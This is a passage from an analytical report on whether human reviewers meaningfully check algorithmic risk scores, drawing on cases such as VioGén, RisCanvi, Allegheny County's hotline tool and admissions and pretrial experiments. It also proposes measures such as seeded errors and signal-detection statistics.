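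IPIC applies rules written by people and does not learn patterns from past cases. The Home Office told the ICO that each business rule includes or excludes certain conditions to recommend which immigration action staff might consider next. It said the aim was to save staff from searching for the next record so they could spend more time on casework. A usable record would be easier to produce for IPIC than for a statistical model, because it could include the exact rule that selected the person.

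Privacy International alleges that the design pushes officials towards accepting recommendations. In August 2025 it complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool, which concerns electronic monitoring. Computer Weekly reports that in the 94-page submission, the group accuses the Home Office of breaching privacy law. Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner’s Office* (2025) draw on freedom-of-information requests by the group and by the Public Law Project, a legal charity.

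How much an official should record when accepting a recommendation depends on what "accept" commits them to. If it only means opening the case next, a single click is reasonable, because the real decision comes later and should have its own record. If the click leads to the recommended action, or if the later decision-maker treats the recommendation as a reason to act, the person affected needs an explanation of the acceptance more than of the rejection. The Home Office's description fits the first meaning, but Privacy International worries that officials will act on the second in practice.

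In November 2024, the regulator decided that the Home Office could withhold details of IPIC's rules from a member of the public, under an exemption that protects the operation of immigration controls (ICO, 2024). The decision did not settle whether the tool is lawful. But it limits who can act as a forum, because a migrant's lawyer who can't see the rules will struggle to ask why one of them selected her client.

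There are good reasons to ask more of people who reject a recommendation. Rejections are usually rarer than acceptances and may reveal faults in the rules, and explaining every routine acceptance in writing would take up the time that the tool should save. But the Home Office could get most of that benefit and still learn about acceptances by requiring the same short reason code for both, with a full explanation for a random sample of each. Experiments are needed to find out whether the extra effort of rejecting a recommendation changes officials' choices, because we can't tell from the training guides.

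### When an override does not hold: RisCanvi

The original score may return even after a reviewer gives good reasons for changing it and her institution accepts them. RisCanvi starts with ten questions. If the result is high risk, staff interview the prisoner and complete a 43-item version, which covers topics from criminal history to family support and rates the risk as low, medium or high. The professional who prepares the report may change a rating she considers wrong. Jordi Camps, a senior official in the prison service, told Pascual in a 2021 interview that this happened in only 1 per cent of cases. That is RisCanvi's published override rate, but it comes without a count of cases or the period it covers.

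The report then goes to a judge who decides on matters such as parole, and prosecutors can oppose release. Singh and Castillo cite a March 2026 article by the journalist Pablo Jiménez Arandia in the newspaper Público for several cases in which staff had lowered a high score and justified the change, but prosecutors still used the tool's score to argue for keeping the person in prison. Their own study didn't examine parole proceedings, so it doesn't confirm these cases or show how common they are.

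Other research makes the reported behaviour plausible. El Món's *Estos son los motivos del bloqueo sistemático de la fiscalía* describes a study by the criminologist Albert González-Jiménez of 2,764 court rulings between 2019 and 2024 on prosecutors' appeals against moving Catalan prisoners to an open regime. He also interviewed prosecutors and concluded that risk-assessment tools give them more room to appeal when a prisoner's profile is medium or high risk. For people convicted of serious offences, an appeal suspends the move, so the prisoner may lose months even if the court eventually agrees with the staff.

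Risk scores also reach courts elsewhere in Spain. Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* (2025) found more than 200 court rulings from 2024 that cited a different, older risk table. Judges and prosecutors who see these scores didn't produce them and may know little about their errors.

Singh and Castillo's error rates for people released in 2019 imply that RisCanvi would flag about 83 of every 1,000 as likely to reoffend, and that about 37 of those 83 would not return to prison for a new crime within five years. A high score is evidence of higher risk, since more than half of those flagged would return, compared with 29 per cent of everyone released that year. But that evidence is far too weak to make the staff's reasons irrelevant.

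A prosecutor may reasonably question an override, because staff make mistakes and a court is a proper forum in which to challenge them. The problem arises when the prosecutor presents the original score as the current assessment and leaves out what the staff found. To prevent this, the prison service could keep the original score but mark it as replaced, and release it only together with the new rating and the reasons for the change. Deleting the original score would stop auditors from checking whether staff lower scores for good reasons, or lower them more often for some groups than for others.

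Those reasons matter especially to the prisoner. infoLibre's *Cuando un algoritmo opaco decide si un preso está listo para reinsertarse* points out that nobody outside the system knows how much weight RisCanvi gives to each factor, which makes the score very hard to contest. If staff record that they lowered his rating because he had finished a treatment programme, his lawyer can produce the certificate and the prosecutor can dispute what it proves, but neither can do much with a rating of "high" alone.

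## How often do reviewers override, and what does the rate show?

Outsiders often have only an override rate to judge whether staff check a risk score, such as the 1 per cent that a Catalan official gave for RisCanvi. These rates differ widely. Hospital doctors dismiss most drug-safety alerts, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a trial in which judges followed a bail recommendation 70 per cent of the time. Police in Spain and job centres in Poland have nearly always kept the computer's answer.

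A low override rate does not prove rubber-stamping, although critics usually cite it as proof. As Calder's case showed, careful reviewers of a very accurate model also rarely override it.

### Spain's VioGén

Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a man who has abused his partner or former partner will attack her again. The interior ministry launched it in 2007, and it covers all of Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) describes the procedure. An officer interviews the woman, consults police databases and any witnesses, and marks each item on a form as present or absent. A formula gives more weight to the items that research has linked most closely to repeat violence.

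Until 2025 the result was one of five levels: negligible, low, medium, high or extreme. The level determines how the police protect the woman, from occasional follow-up calls to a 24-hour guard. It also determined how soon they had to assess her again. According to Martínez, García and colleagues, the limit was 60 days for a low level and 72 hours for an extreme one. A woman whose level was too low therefore got less protection and waited longer for a reassessment that could correct it.

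AlgorithmWatch reports that officers may raise the level by hand if they see a higher risk, but it doesn't mention a power to lower it. If they can only raise it, an officer who thinks a level is too high must leave it unchanged, and her decision will count as agreement in the statistics. The officer who reviews the level also entered the answers used to calculate it. If the result surprises her, she might change an answer, which would correct the level without an override.

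Officers reportedly keep VioGén's risk level in about 95 per cent of cases. AlgorithmWatch took this figure from a 2014 study. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing group Eticas, repeats it in the present tense and credits it to Zurita Bayona, who wrote a doctoral thesis on the subject in 2014. Sanz Gallardo's *AI that suggests solutions* (2026) attributes it to the Eticas audit, so readers could easily mistake a 12-year-old figure for a recent one. Officials also gave a figure of about 95 per cent to the New York Times in 2024, in an article republished in The Star. The article gives neither a count of cases nor a period, so the officials may have calculated the figure afresh or repeated the old one.

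It is also unclear whether the 95 per cent figure counts scores or officers. Eticas writes that 95 per cent of scores remain unaltered, but also that 95 per cent of officers chose not to alter the score. If every officer changes one score in 20, all of them may be checking, but if 5 per cent of officers make all the changes, the rest never override anything.

It would also help to know whether the figure covers first assessments, reassessments or both. *Instrucción 1/2025* (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025), the interior ministry's current protocol, reports that by January 2025 police had assessed about 831,500 women more than 7.1 million times, an average of between eight and nine assessments each. An officer who reassesses a stable case has less reason to override than one who meets a woman for the first time, so a combined rate could be low even if officers often override at first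 interviews.

### The 98 homicides

In January 2022, Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack in their home near Madrid. An officer entered her answers to 35 questions. According to a police report, she was tired and wanted to end the interview and go home. VioGén rated her risk as low, and the police accepted the rating. Her husband was free the next day, and seven weeks later he killed her. Neighbours had heard her screams during the January attack, but they told the New York Times that the police never interviewed them.

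By 2024, current or former partners had killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed since 2007. The ministry declined to disclose the women's risk levels. The newspaper instead analysed reports published by a Spanish judicial agency between 2010 and 2022, which included the levels of 98 women who were later killed. VioGén had rated 55 of them as negligible or low risk. Sanz Gallardo gives this as 55 of 247, which mixes up the two groups and lowers the share from 56 to 22 per cent.

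The ministry objected that the 98 cases do not give an accurate picture of VioGén, because some killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and in others the killer was a different partner. It also argued that homicide is too rare to predict accurately.

In 2024, 83 per cent of the 92,000 women with active cases had low ratings. If the ratings were unrelated to the risk of being killed, about 81 of the 98 women killed should have had low ratings. The actual number was 55, so the ratings seem to carry some information, although most of the deaths were still among the women who received the least police protection. This comparison is rough because the deaths and cases come from different periods, and women with higher ratings also had more protection.

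None of this shows how well the officers reviewed the scores. Judging that would require knowing what information they had in the 55 cases and how many other women are alive because an officer raised a low rating.

A later attack also does not prove that a low rating was wrong. According to the ministry's figures, 14 per cent of women rated low, and 8 per cent of those rated negligible, reported further harm. A low rating can be right for a group even if some of the women in it are attacked again, just as a 40 per cent risk was right for defendants with Ellis's answers. Hemid's rating looks more doubtful because the police had not gathered evidence that was available next door.

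### What VioGén 2 changed

Spain's police switched to new software, VioGén 2, in October 2024, according to *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (Ministry of Territorial Policy, 2025). The new protocol took effect on 30 June 2025. According to the trade union CCOO, it abolishes the "negligible" level, making "low" the lowest rating. Sanz Gallardo adds that officers must now collect qualitative information about the woman's circumstances, and that women receive personalised protection plans. She sees the reform as an attempt to give officers more discretion, but the only acceptance rate she cites predates it.

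El País' *El sistema Viogén ampliará sus indicadores de riesgo* (2026) reports that the ministry also intends to revise the questions this year and add signs such as attempted strangulation, attacks during pregnancy and digital abuse. The system is handling more cases than in 2024, with 111,166 active and supervised in September, according to Baena's *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas de violencia* (2026).

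Madrid's regional government has asked for a thorough review of the questionnaires. It found that three of the last four women allegedly killed by partners or former partners in the region since October 2025 had a low rating. Four deaths are too few to judge the new version by, and the low group now presumably includes women whom the old system would have rated negligible.

Abolishing a risk level can also change the override rate. Under the old system, an officer who raised a woman's rating from negligible to low was overriding VioGén. Now VioGén would rate her low from the start and the officer would accept it, so the override rate would fall even if he checked the case just as carefully.

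A university team is testing and recalibrating the system. The team's leader, Fernando Miró, told El Español (2026), in *VioGén 2.0, el nuevo sistema del Gobierno que 'blinda' a víctimas*, that the ministry will not let an algorithm decide alone and that professionals make the decisions. An acceptance rate of 95 per cent does not show whether he is right. Outside researchers would need data on individual cases to find out, and the government has refused to open the algorithm to an outside audit.

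### Job centres in Poland and immigration officers in the United States

From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. Staff could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported in 2015 that staff did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Poland abandoned the system in 2019.

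A rate that low at least limits how many errors the reviewers can have corrected. If 10 per cent of the profiles were wrong, staff who changed 1 per cent of all profiles can have corrected at most a tenth of the errors, even if every change was justified. If only half a per cent were wrong, the same staff could have caught them all. The rate is therefore much more informative alongside an estimate of how often the model is wrong.

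Since 2013, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used the Risk Classification Assessment to help officers decide whom to detain. The tool rates the danger a person poses and their risk of absconding. It could originally recommend release, but Reuters reported in 2018 that ICE had removed that option the previous year. In a lawsuit filed in 2020, the New York Civil Liberties Union calculated from ICE's records that ICE's New York office had released about 47 per cent of people with low-risk ratings between 2013 and June 2017, and about 3 per cent from then until September 2019.

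Neither percentage is an override rate, because both are shares of everyone rated low-risk, whatever the tool recommended. But the case shows how an agency could lower its override rate by changing what the tool recommends. An officer's decision to detain a low-risk person counts as an override when the tool recommends release, but as agreement once the tool is changed to recommend detention.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

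Suppose a model scores 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. Each case has only two possible answers, so overriding a wrong score corrects it and overriding a right one creates an error.

Reviewer A overrides 50 cases at random. On average, 5 of them have wrong scores and 45 have right ones. The other 95 wrong scores stand and she adds 45 errors, so 140 decisions are wrong, compared with 100 without her.

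Reviewer B reads the files. She also overrides 50 cases, but 40 of them have wrong scores and 10 have right ones. She leaves 60 errors in place and adds 10, so the total falls to 70.

Both reviewers have an override rate of 5 per cent. With 100 wrong scores and 50 overrides, the final number of errors could be anywhere from 50, if every override corrects a wrong score, to 150, if every override replaces a correct score with a wrong one.

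A better measure of scrutiny is the override rate on wrong scores minus the override rate on right scores. Reviewer A overrides 5 of the 100 wrong scores and 45 of the 900 right ones, which is 5 per cent of each, so the difference is zero. Reviewer B overrides 40 per cent of the wrong scores and 1.1 per cent of the right ones, a difference of about 39 percentage points. A reviewer who overrides every score, or none, would also get zero.

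This measure still combines two things, how well a reviewer can distinguish wrong scores from right ones and how willing she is to override at all. Signal detection theory, which grew out of problems such as spotting aircraft on a radar screen, separates them. Let *H* be the override rate on wrong scores and *F* the rate on right scores. Sensitivity is then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

and bias is

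*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and lower percentages become negative. A sensitivity of zero means the reviewer can't tell wrong scores from right ones. A high *c* means she needs strong evidence before she overrides. For reviewer B, *z*(0.40) is about −0.25 and *z*(0.011) is about −2.29, which gives a sensitivity of about 2.0.

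Now suppose that B becomes more suspicious without getting any better at telling the scores apart.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | B when more suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides of the 100 wrong scores | 5 | 40 | 85 |
| Overrides of the 900 right scores | 45 | 10 | 140 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% | 22.5% |
| Rate on wrong scores minus rate on right scores | 0 points | 39 points | 69 points |
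| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Bias (*c*) | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Errors after review | 140 | 70 | 155 |

When B is more suspicious, she catches more than twice as many wrong scores and her difference rises to 69 points, but she leaves more errors than there would be without any review. Right scores are nine times as common as wrong ones here, so overriding even a modest share of right scores adds many errors. An institution should therefore publish *H* and *F* separately, together with the model's error rate.

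Bias can shift without the reviewer noticing. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared people who received an AI recommendation with people who received AI help without one. The recommendations changed how much evidence people required before deciding, but did not improve their ability to tell cases apart. Experts were better at this than novices, yet their thresholds were just as susceptible to the shift.

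### How to measure scrutiny

To calculate *H* and *F*, an institution must know which scores were wrong. It knows this for seeded cases because it introduced the errors itself. Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way. Software inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag and records whether the screener reports it. The screener then learns that it was a test.

Calder could do the same with 200 closed loan files, so that no real applicant is at risk. In 100, it would enter an income far below the one on the payslips, so that the model wrongly recommends refusal. The other 100 would contain correct refusals. The clerks' overrides in the first group give *H*, and those in the second give *F*. Without the second group, a clerk who overrode every recommendation would appear perfect.

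Calder's clerks would catch almost none of the false incomes, because their screen doesn't currently show the payslips. The test result would then show a fault in Calder's procedure, so the company should not use it to discipline the clerks.

One clerk will rarely see enough seeded cases to measure her catch rate precisely. If she catches 8 out of 20, her measured rate is 40 per cent, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 64 per cent. Combining the results of a whole team is therefore safer than ranking its members.

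Seeded errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a way to check this in software security, where one AI model writes code and another looks for flaws in it. He divides the checker's miss rate on the first model's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws planted independently. A result of 1 means that the checker does equally well on both. Suppose Calder's clerks miss 20 per cent of the seeded errors, but a later audit finds that they missed 60 per cent of the model's real ones. The ratio is 3, which means that they missed real errors three times as often as seeded ones. Ghanem hypothesises that the ratio will be higher for people who see the machine's answer before forming their own.

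VioGén would be hard to test with seeded cases during normal work, because officers interview the women in person. Officers could instead assess written or filmed cases during training. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including known-wrong cases in training. It also says that overriding should not harm a reviewer's career where managers measure throughput, since a reviewer who spots an error may otherwise let it pass to save time.

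Seeding changes the behaviour it measures. Ghanem cites research by Parasuraman and Manzey in which experts stopped paying close attention to automation that was nearly always right, and started again when its reliability varied. So regular seeding may keep reviewers alert, but a catch rate from a month with many seeded cases may not apply to a month without them.

Another measure compares the judgement a reviewer records before seeing the score with her final verdict. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher on how AI influences human decisions, recommended recording a judgement first to the New York Times. Suppose a clerk writes "lend" in 50 files, then sees a score recommending refusal in each. Calder has deliberately put errors in 10 of these scores, and the other 40 are right. If the clerk switches to refusal in all 50, she is deferring to the score, but if she keeps "lend" in most of the 10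 and switches in most of the 40, she is using the evidence to decide when to change her mind.

An institution can also show the score in a random half of cases and hide it in the rest. If clerks refuse 60 per cent of applicants when the score is hidden and 99 per cent of similar applicants when it is visible, the score accounts for the 39-percentage-point difference. This difference measures the score's influence but not the clerks' scrutiny, because clerks should follow a good score. To measure scrutiny, the institution would have to compare the effects of correct and incorrect scores, as researchers could at the child-maltreatment hotline after its tool displayed errors. Hiding scores at random is also harder to justify ethically if the scores help to protect people, as VioGén's may.

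Review times are the easiest evidence to collect. Ghanem suggests comparing the time available for a decision with the time a competent reviewer needs. Calder could also compare how long clerks spend on seeded wrong scores and on correct ones. A clerk who notices that the payslip doesn't match the recorded income should usually take longer over that file, although an expert might spot the error at once. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends examining review times alongside the reasons for rejections, reviewers' training and qualitative reviews of individual cases.

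Ghanem would also compare the override rate with the model's measured error rate. He argues that an operator who never overrides a machine that sometimes makes errors is not reviewing. That is too strict for small samples. If 1 per cent of scores are wrong, a reviewer who sees 20 cases has an 82 per cent chance of encountering no errors. Matching rates are not reassuring either. If reviewer A had overridden 100 cases at random, her override rate would have equalled the model's error rate of 10 per cent, but she would have corrected 10 errors and created 90, leaving 180 in total.

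### Outcomes that nobody sees

Waiting to see which scores turn out to be wrong often doesn't work because, as with Ellis's bail, the decision determines whether anyone can observe the outcome. If Calder's clerk confirms a refusal, Calder never learns whether the applicant would have repaid the loan. If she overrides it, Calder lends the money and finds out. Calder therefore sees her mistaken overrides as unpaid loans, but can't see which refusals she was wrong to confirm. A manager who looks only at the visible results will conclude that overriding is the risky choice.

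Suppose clerks override 100 refusals and 20 of those borrowers default. The manager can't assume that 20 per cent of the applicants whose refusals stood would also have defaulted, because the clerks presumably chose the applicants with the best payslips. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision-maker's choices determine which cases have a known outcome.

VioGén has a different version of the problem. The police can learn about later attacks at every risk level, at least when women report them, but the level also affects how well the police protect each woman. Suppose an officer raises a woman's level from low to high, patrols begin, and no attack follows. The override may have been unnecessary, or it may have saved the woman's life. If the officer leaves the level low and an attack follows, the error is visible. Counting attacks would therefore make some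 overrides that prevented attacks look mistaken.

Underreporting makes it harder to tell whether a low rating was correct. A woman named Luz told the New York Times that VioGén repeatedly rated her risk as low because she was too afraid and ashamed to give the police complete information. Her rating rose to extreme after she worked with a specialist lawyer. If she had stopped going to the police, her low rating would have appeared in the statistics as a success.

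Calder could solve part of its problem by lending to a small random sample of the applicants its model rejects and its clerks would refuse. It would lose some money but learn how many refusals were wrong. Police cannot reasonably withhold protection at random from women they believe to be in danger. They could give extra protection to a random sample of women with low ratings, which would show how much the protection helps, but not what would have happened to each woman without it. Seeded cases avoid these difficulties because the institution knows the right answers in advance, but they test only for errors it thought to create.

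### When the screen tells reviewers where to look

Institutions may try to help reviewers by showing them how reliable each output is. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) proposes that a second AI model rate how well the first model's recommendation fits the evidence and the applicable policy. If either rating is medium or low, the screen flags the recommendation for review and offers the expert a way to override it.

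Such a flag could direct scarce attention to the weakest recommendations, but it makes override rates harder to interpret. Tempest-Walters acknowledges that experts who see a low rating may override more often because of the rating itself. Suppose Calder flagged 100 refusals at random. Its clerks might override 20 per cent of those and 4 per cent of the rest, just because a warning makes people uneasy. The higher rate would not then be evidence that the flags identify bad scores, because the flags themselves would have caused it. Tempest-Walters therefore plans to test the ratings mainly against later outcomes, but the problem of missing outcomes returns wherever the decision determines which outcomes can be observed.

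Calder could instead calculate the flag for every case but hide it in a random half. If clerks override the same scores more often when the flag is visible, the difference is the flag's effect. Seeded cases in both halves would show whether the flag helps clerks find wrong scores or only makes them override more.

Experts may also examine high-stakes cases more closely, so they can override more often there even if the model is no less accurate. Tempest-Walters would compare cases of similar severity to distinguish the effect of closer review from that of lower model accuracy. For VioGén, this would mean comparing officers' changes among women at the same initial risk level, because a single national rate combines cases where a woman's life may be in danger with routine follow-ups.

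## Do reviewers notice when a score is wrong?

A technical fault at the child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, distorted thousands of the risk scores that staff saw. This gave researchers an alternative to seeded cases.

### The fault in Allegheny County

People call the hotline to report suspected child abuse or neglect, and a call worker decides whether to send each report for investigation. In August 2016 the county added a risk score from 1 to 20. The software estimates how likely each child is to enter care outside the home and how likely somebody is to report the child again. It shows the worker the highest score for any child in the report. If any child scores 18 or more for care outside the home, a flag appears, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

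The software looked up the family's history in county databases when the report came in. Some lookups wrongly returned zero, so the software could treat a family with several earlier investigations as if it had none. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores that workers saw with the scores that correct data would have produced. Their later and fuller analysis covers 10,946 reports, up to December 2017, in which workers were free to decide. The displayed score was too low in 53 per cent of them and too high in 24 per cent. Many of the differences were small, and some arose only because the county's information about the adults in a case changed after the call. But the flag was missing from 1,958 of the 2,849 reports that should have had it.

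Workers in De-Arteaga and colleagues' first study did not simply follow the displayed score. Among reports that displayed a score between 11 and 15, they ordered an investigation for almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low, compared with around 30 per cent of the others. After investigating, the county opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, but for only 15 per cent of the others. Even very large errors didn't seem to mislead the workers. Among reports that deserved a flag, they were as likely to order an investigation when the displayed score for care outside the home was more than 12 points too low as when the flag appeared.

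The fuller analysis compares reports with the same correct score, adjusting for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. The odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was right. This is puzzling, because a worker who recognized and disregarded every error would investigate these reports at the same rate, whatever score was displayed.

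De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the underestimated families really were at higher risk, because the fault did not affect cases at random. They could use other information about a case to predict, with moderate accuracy, how far off its score would be. A false zero presumably distorts the score most for families with long histories, and a worker who reads such a history may order an investigation without noticing that the score looks low. The study therefore shows that workers did not follow the score blindly, but not that they spotted the errors.

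It also covers only one type of error. A score counts as wrong here if it differs from what the model would have produced with correct data, like Ellis's 14 points when the database still lists the dropped trespass case. A score based on correct data counts as right, even if it badly misstates a family's risk.

The investigations suggest that the workers had good reason to worry about the underestimated families. Among investigated reports, the odds that the county offered services or reopened an earlier case were about 2.8 times as high when the score was too low as in comparable reports with a correct score. But the selective labels problem arises again here. Nobody investigated the reports that workers closed, so we can't tell from the study how many children in danger they missed.

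### Flags that should not have appeared

There is much less evidence on false alarms, because only 41 reports in the fuller analysis wrongly displayed a flag. The first study's results were reassuring, because workers sent only 57 per cent of wrongly flagged reports for investigation, compared with 66 per cent of all flagged reports.

The later analysis instead compared wrongly flagged reports with similar reports that had no flag. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high with the false flag, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. With so few cases, neither result met the researchers' strict standard for statistical significance. The two studies are compatible, because workers may have partly discounted a false flag and still given it too much weight.

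Even if the flag did mislead workers, automation bias is only one possible reason. Workers had to ask a supervisor before closing a flagged report, and some may have left reports open to avoid the effort and the questions. A false warning from an experienced colleague might have misled them just as much, since wrong information tends to mislead people whatever its source. To isolate automation bias, a researcher would have to remove the need for approval and give some workers the same false warning from a human.

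The direction of an error may affect whether reviewers correct it. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare their findings with a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) of Maryland courts, where people had miscalculated some recommended sentences. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high by mistake. When a recommendation for a violent offence was mistakenly too low, judges became more lenient. Allegheny's workers resisted errors that made a family look safe, and may have followed errors that made it look dangerous. In both places, reviewers may have been better at catching errors that went against what they were already inclined to do.

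Allegheny's workers also don't seem to have discovered the fault itself. The screen showed the score but not the data behind it, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have found the fault if they had seen those data. They also warn that workers who are shown the data might trust that summary and stop reading the original records. If the county had kept override records with a code for wrong inputs, a cluster of those codes might have exposed the fault sooner, but workers can't choose that code if they can't see the inputs.

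### What caseworkers said about the scores

Recordings of workers discussing a score with colleagues are better evidence of what they thought of it than data on their decisions. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of maltreatment.

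Douglas County's tool also gives a score from 1 to 20 for the chance that the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. It uses 460 pieces of data about the family's past, but nothing from the current report. The teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report. They went through the family's history, read the new allegations and discussed whether to investigate. The county randomly assigned some reports to teams that could open the score after this discussion, and it told those teams to consider the score before making their final decision.

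When the score matched what a team had already decided, the team accepted it and moved on. One caseworker said that if the score supports your decision, "you're good". The researchers never saw a team question a score that matched its decision. If a team misjudged a family and the score was wrong in the same direction, nothing in this routine would have revealed the mistake.

Teams found scores in the middle of the range unhelpful. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another described such scores as "useless". One team dismissed an 8 as though it meant a fifty-fifty chance of removal, although a child with that score had less than a 5 per cent chance. Even at 20, the top of the scale, the chance was 35 per cent. The screen displayed the percentage beside the score, but the teams discussed only the score.

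When a score conflicted with their decision, caseworkers usually explained it away. They argued that the tool lacked context or gave too much weight to old events or to particular factors such as alcohol. One team closed a report of neglect despite a score of 19. A caseworker pointed out that the boy didn't seem malnourished, had soap to wash with and had eventually made it home from school.

Some of these explanations were sound, because the tool had no information about a recent divorce or an injury described in the current report. But some caseworkers wrongly expected a high score because a parent had a criminal record, which the tool did not use. The teams' three hours of training did not cover the technical details, and some members admitted they hadn't read the training materials.

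Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed a decision. In one, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse, then saw a score of 16 and went back to the child's unexplained cuts. One caseworker thought scratching could have caused them, but another pointed out that the report had not ruled out abuse. In the other case, a team had closed a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker said she wasn't comfortable with that, and the team alerted the colleagues handling the open case and proposed combining the two.

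The researchers also tested whether teams were more likely to investigate reports with higher scores, and found no significant association (p = 0.72). The sample is small, so this result is imprecise. Based on the published figures, the plausible difference in the odds of an investigation for a score ten points higher ranges from a 60 per cent decrease to an 80 per cent increase.

Finding no association is also a little strange, because if the caseworkers' judgements and the tool's scores both reflect risk, they should overlap even if nobody looks at the scores. In Allegheny, workers were already more likely to investigate high-risk reports before they had scores. The Douglas County teams may have been judging something different from what their tool predicts. The tool uses a family's past to predict removal over two years, while the team has to decide whether this week's allegation deserves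 a visit.

The teams were clearly not rubber-stamping the scores, since they reached their own view first and kept it in nearly every case. But this doesn't show that they scrutinized the scores, because nobody knows which ones were wrong. The caseworkers' comments suggest that they doubted a score mainly because it differed from their own view. Caseworkers can use "too much history" to dismiss any high score for a family with a long record, whether the family is dangerous or not. The team that looked at the child's cuts again because of the score came closer to scrutiny.

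The caseworkers might have been right to dismiss every conflicting score, since a score that doesn't account for the current allegation may deserve little weight once several trained people have discussed that allegation. We can't tell from the transcripts whether they were right. The recordings also come from one county soon after it introduced the tool. The county has since updated the tool, and its teams moved to online meetings during the pandemic. The caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them, but not what the researchers wanted to find out.

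### Two scores for the same applicant

A more direct test would show reviewers deliberately inaccurate scores for some real people and accurate ones for others, but that would be unethical. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, a study at a highly selective American university. They built two models that predicted admission about equally well, one trained on a single year of past applications and the other on two. The models' scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, differed for 73 per cent of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications in the 2022 admissions cycle, admissions officers saw the score from one of the models, chosen at random, and didn't know which model it came from.

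The models disagreed about 14,305 applicants. The university admitted about 4.4 per cent of them when the officers saw the higher score and 4.0 per cent when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). If the score had swayed the officers, the effect should have been clearest when the two models' scores were far apart. But the estimates for larger gaps were erratic, with some showing higher admission rates when officers saw the higher score and others when they saw the lower one.

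Lee and colleagues can rule out an average effect larger than about one percentage point. But for applicants with a 4 per cent chance of admission, one point would increase that chance by a quarter, so the experiment does not rule out an effect that applicants would care about.

Lee and colleagues warn that their result does not show that the officers were providing the oversight that policies on human review assume. Officers who ignored the score would produce the same result as officers who gave it some weight but knew not to make much of a difference of a point or two. There was also no error for the officers to catch, because neither model was known to be worse and there is no correct answer to who deserves a place.

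The university presented the score as a rough guide to which files might need attention, and no cut-off depended on it. The officers also had recommendation letters, which neither model had used. They might have responded differently to a score that came with a recommended action, as Kentucky's judges did after 2011.

### Experiments with known outcomes

Experimenters can choose cases whose outcomes they already know and control what participants see. For *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen recruited people online in March 2019 to assess either defendants before trial or applicants for loans. They analysed results from 1,156 participants in the pretrial task and 732 in the loan task. Presumably, nearly all of them had no professional experience of such decisions. Each participant read 40 short profiles of real people and estimated the risk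 that the defendant would miss court or be arrested again, or that the borrower would default. Some participants saw no score, while others saw a model's estimate in one of five formats. Participants earned more money for more accurate estimates.

Green and Chen measured how strongly the score influenced each estimate:

*I* = (*p* − *b*) / (*r* − *b*)

Here *p* is the participant's estimate, *r* is the model's, and *b* is the estimate without the model's help. Suppose people estimate a defendant's risk at 30 per cent on their own and the model's estimate is 50. A participant who sees the score and answers 40 has moved halfway towards it, so *I* is 0.5. *I* is 0 for someone who ignores the score and 1 for someone who copies it.

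If participants could tell good scores from bad ones, *I* would be higher when the model was more accurate. Green and Chen checked this for all five formats in both tasks and found no relationship in six of the ten tests. In three others, all in the pretrial task, participants relied less on the score when it was better. They relied more on better scores in only one test, in which the loan model came with an explanation of what had raised or lowered its estimate. The same kind of explanation had the opposite result in the pretrial task. More confident participants were never reliably more accurate.

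Even so, the scores helped. Accuracy ran from 0 to 1, with 1 for perfect predictions.

| | Pretrial task | Loan task |
|---|---|---|
| Participants without a score | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Participants with a plain score | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Participants who made their own estimate, then saw the score | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

People can therefore benefit from a score without being able to tell when it is wrong. If the model is more accurate than they are, moving towards its score will usually improve their estimates, even if they misjudge when to do so.

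The experiment made poor scores very hard to detect. Participants saw the same facts that the model had used, plus race and gender in the pretrial task, but had no other sources, such as a court register or a letter from a charity. Green and Chen also judged each score by what happened later, so even a well-calibrated 30 per cent counted as a poor score if the defendant then missed court. No reviewer could have known that in advance. The experiment is therefore better evidence about reviewers who have no information of their own to add than about reviewers in general.

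It also provides evidence of selective acceptance, which means following a score more readily for some people than for others. When the plain score was higher than people's unaided estimates, its influence was 0.50 for Black defendants, meaning participants moved halfway towards it, but only 0.12 for white defendants. An overall override rate would not show this difference. The gap fell from 0.38 to 0.07 when participants made their own estimate first.

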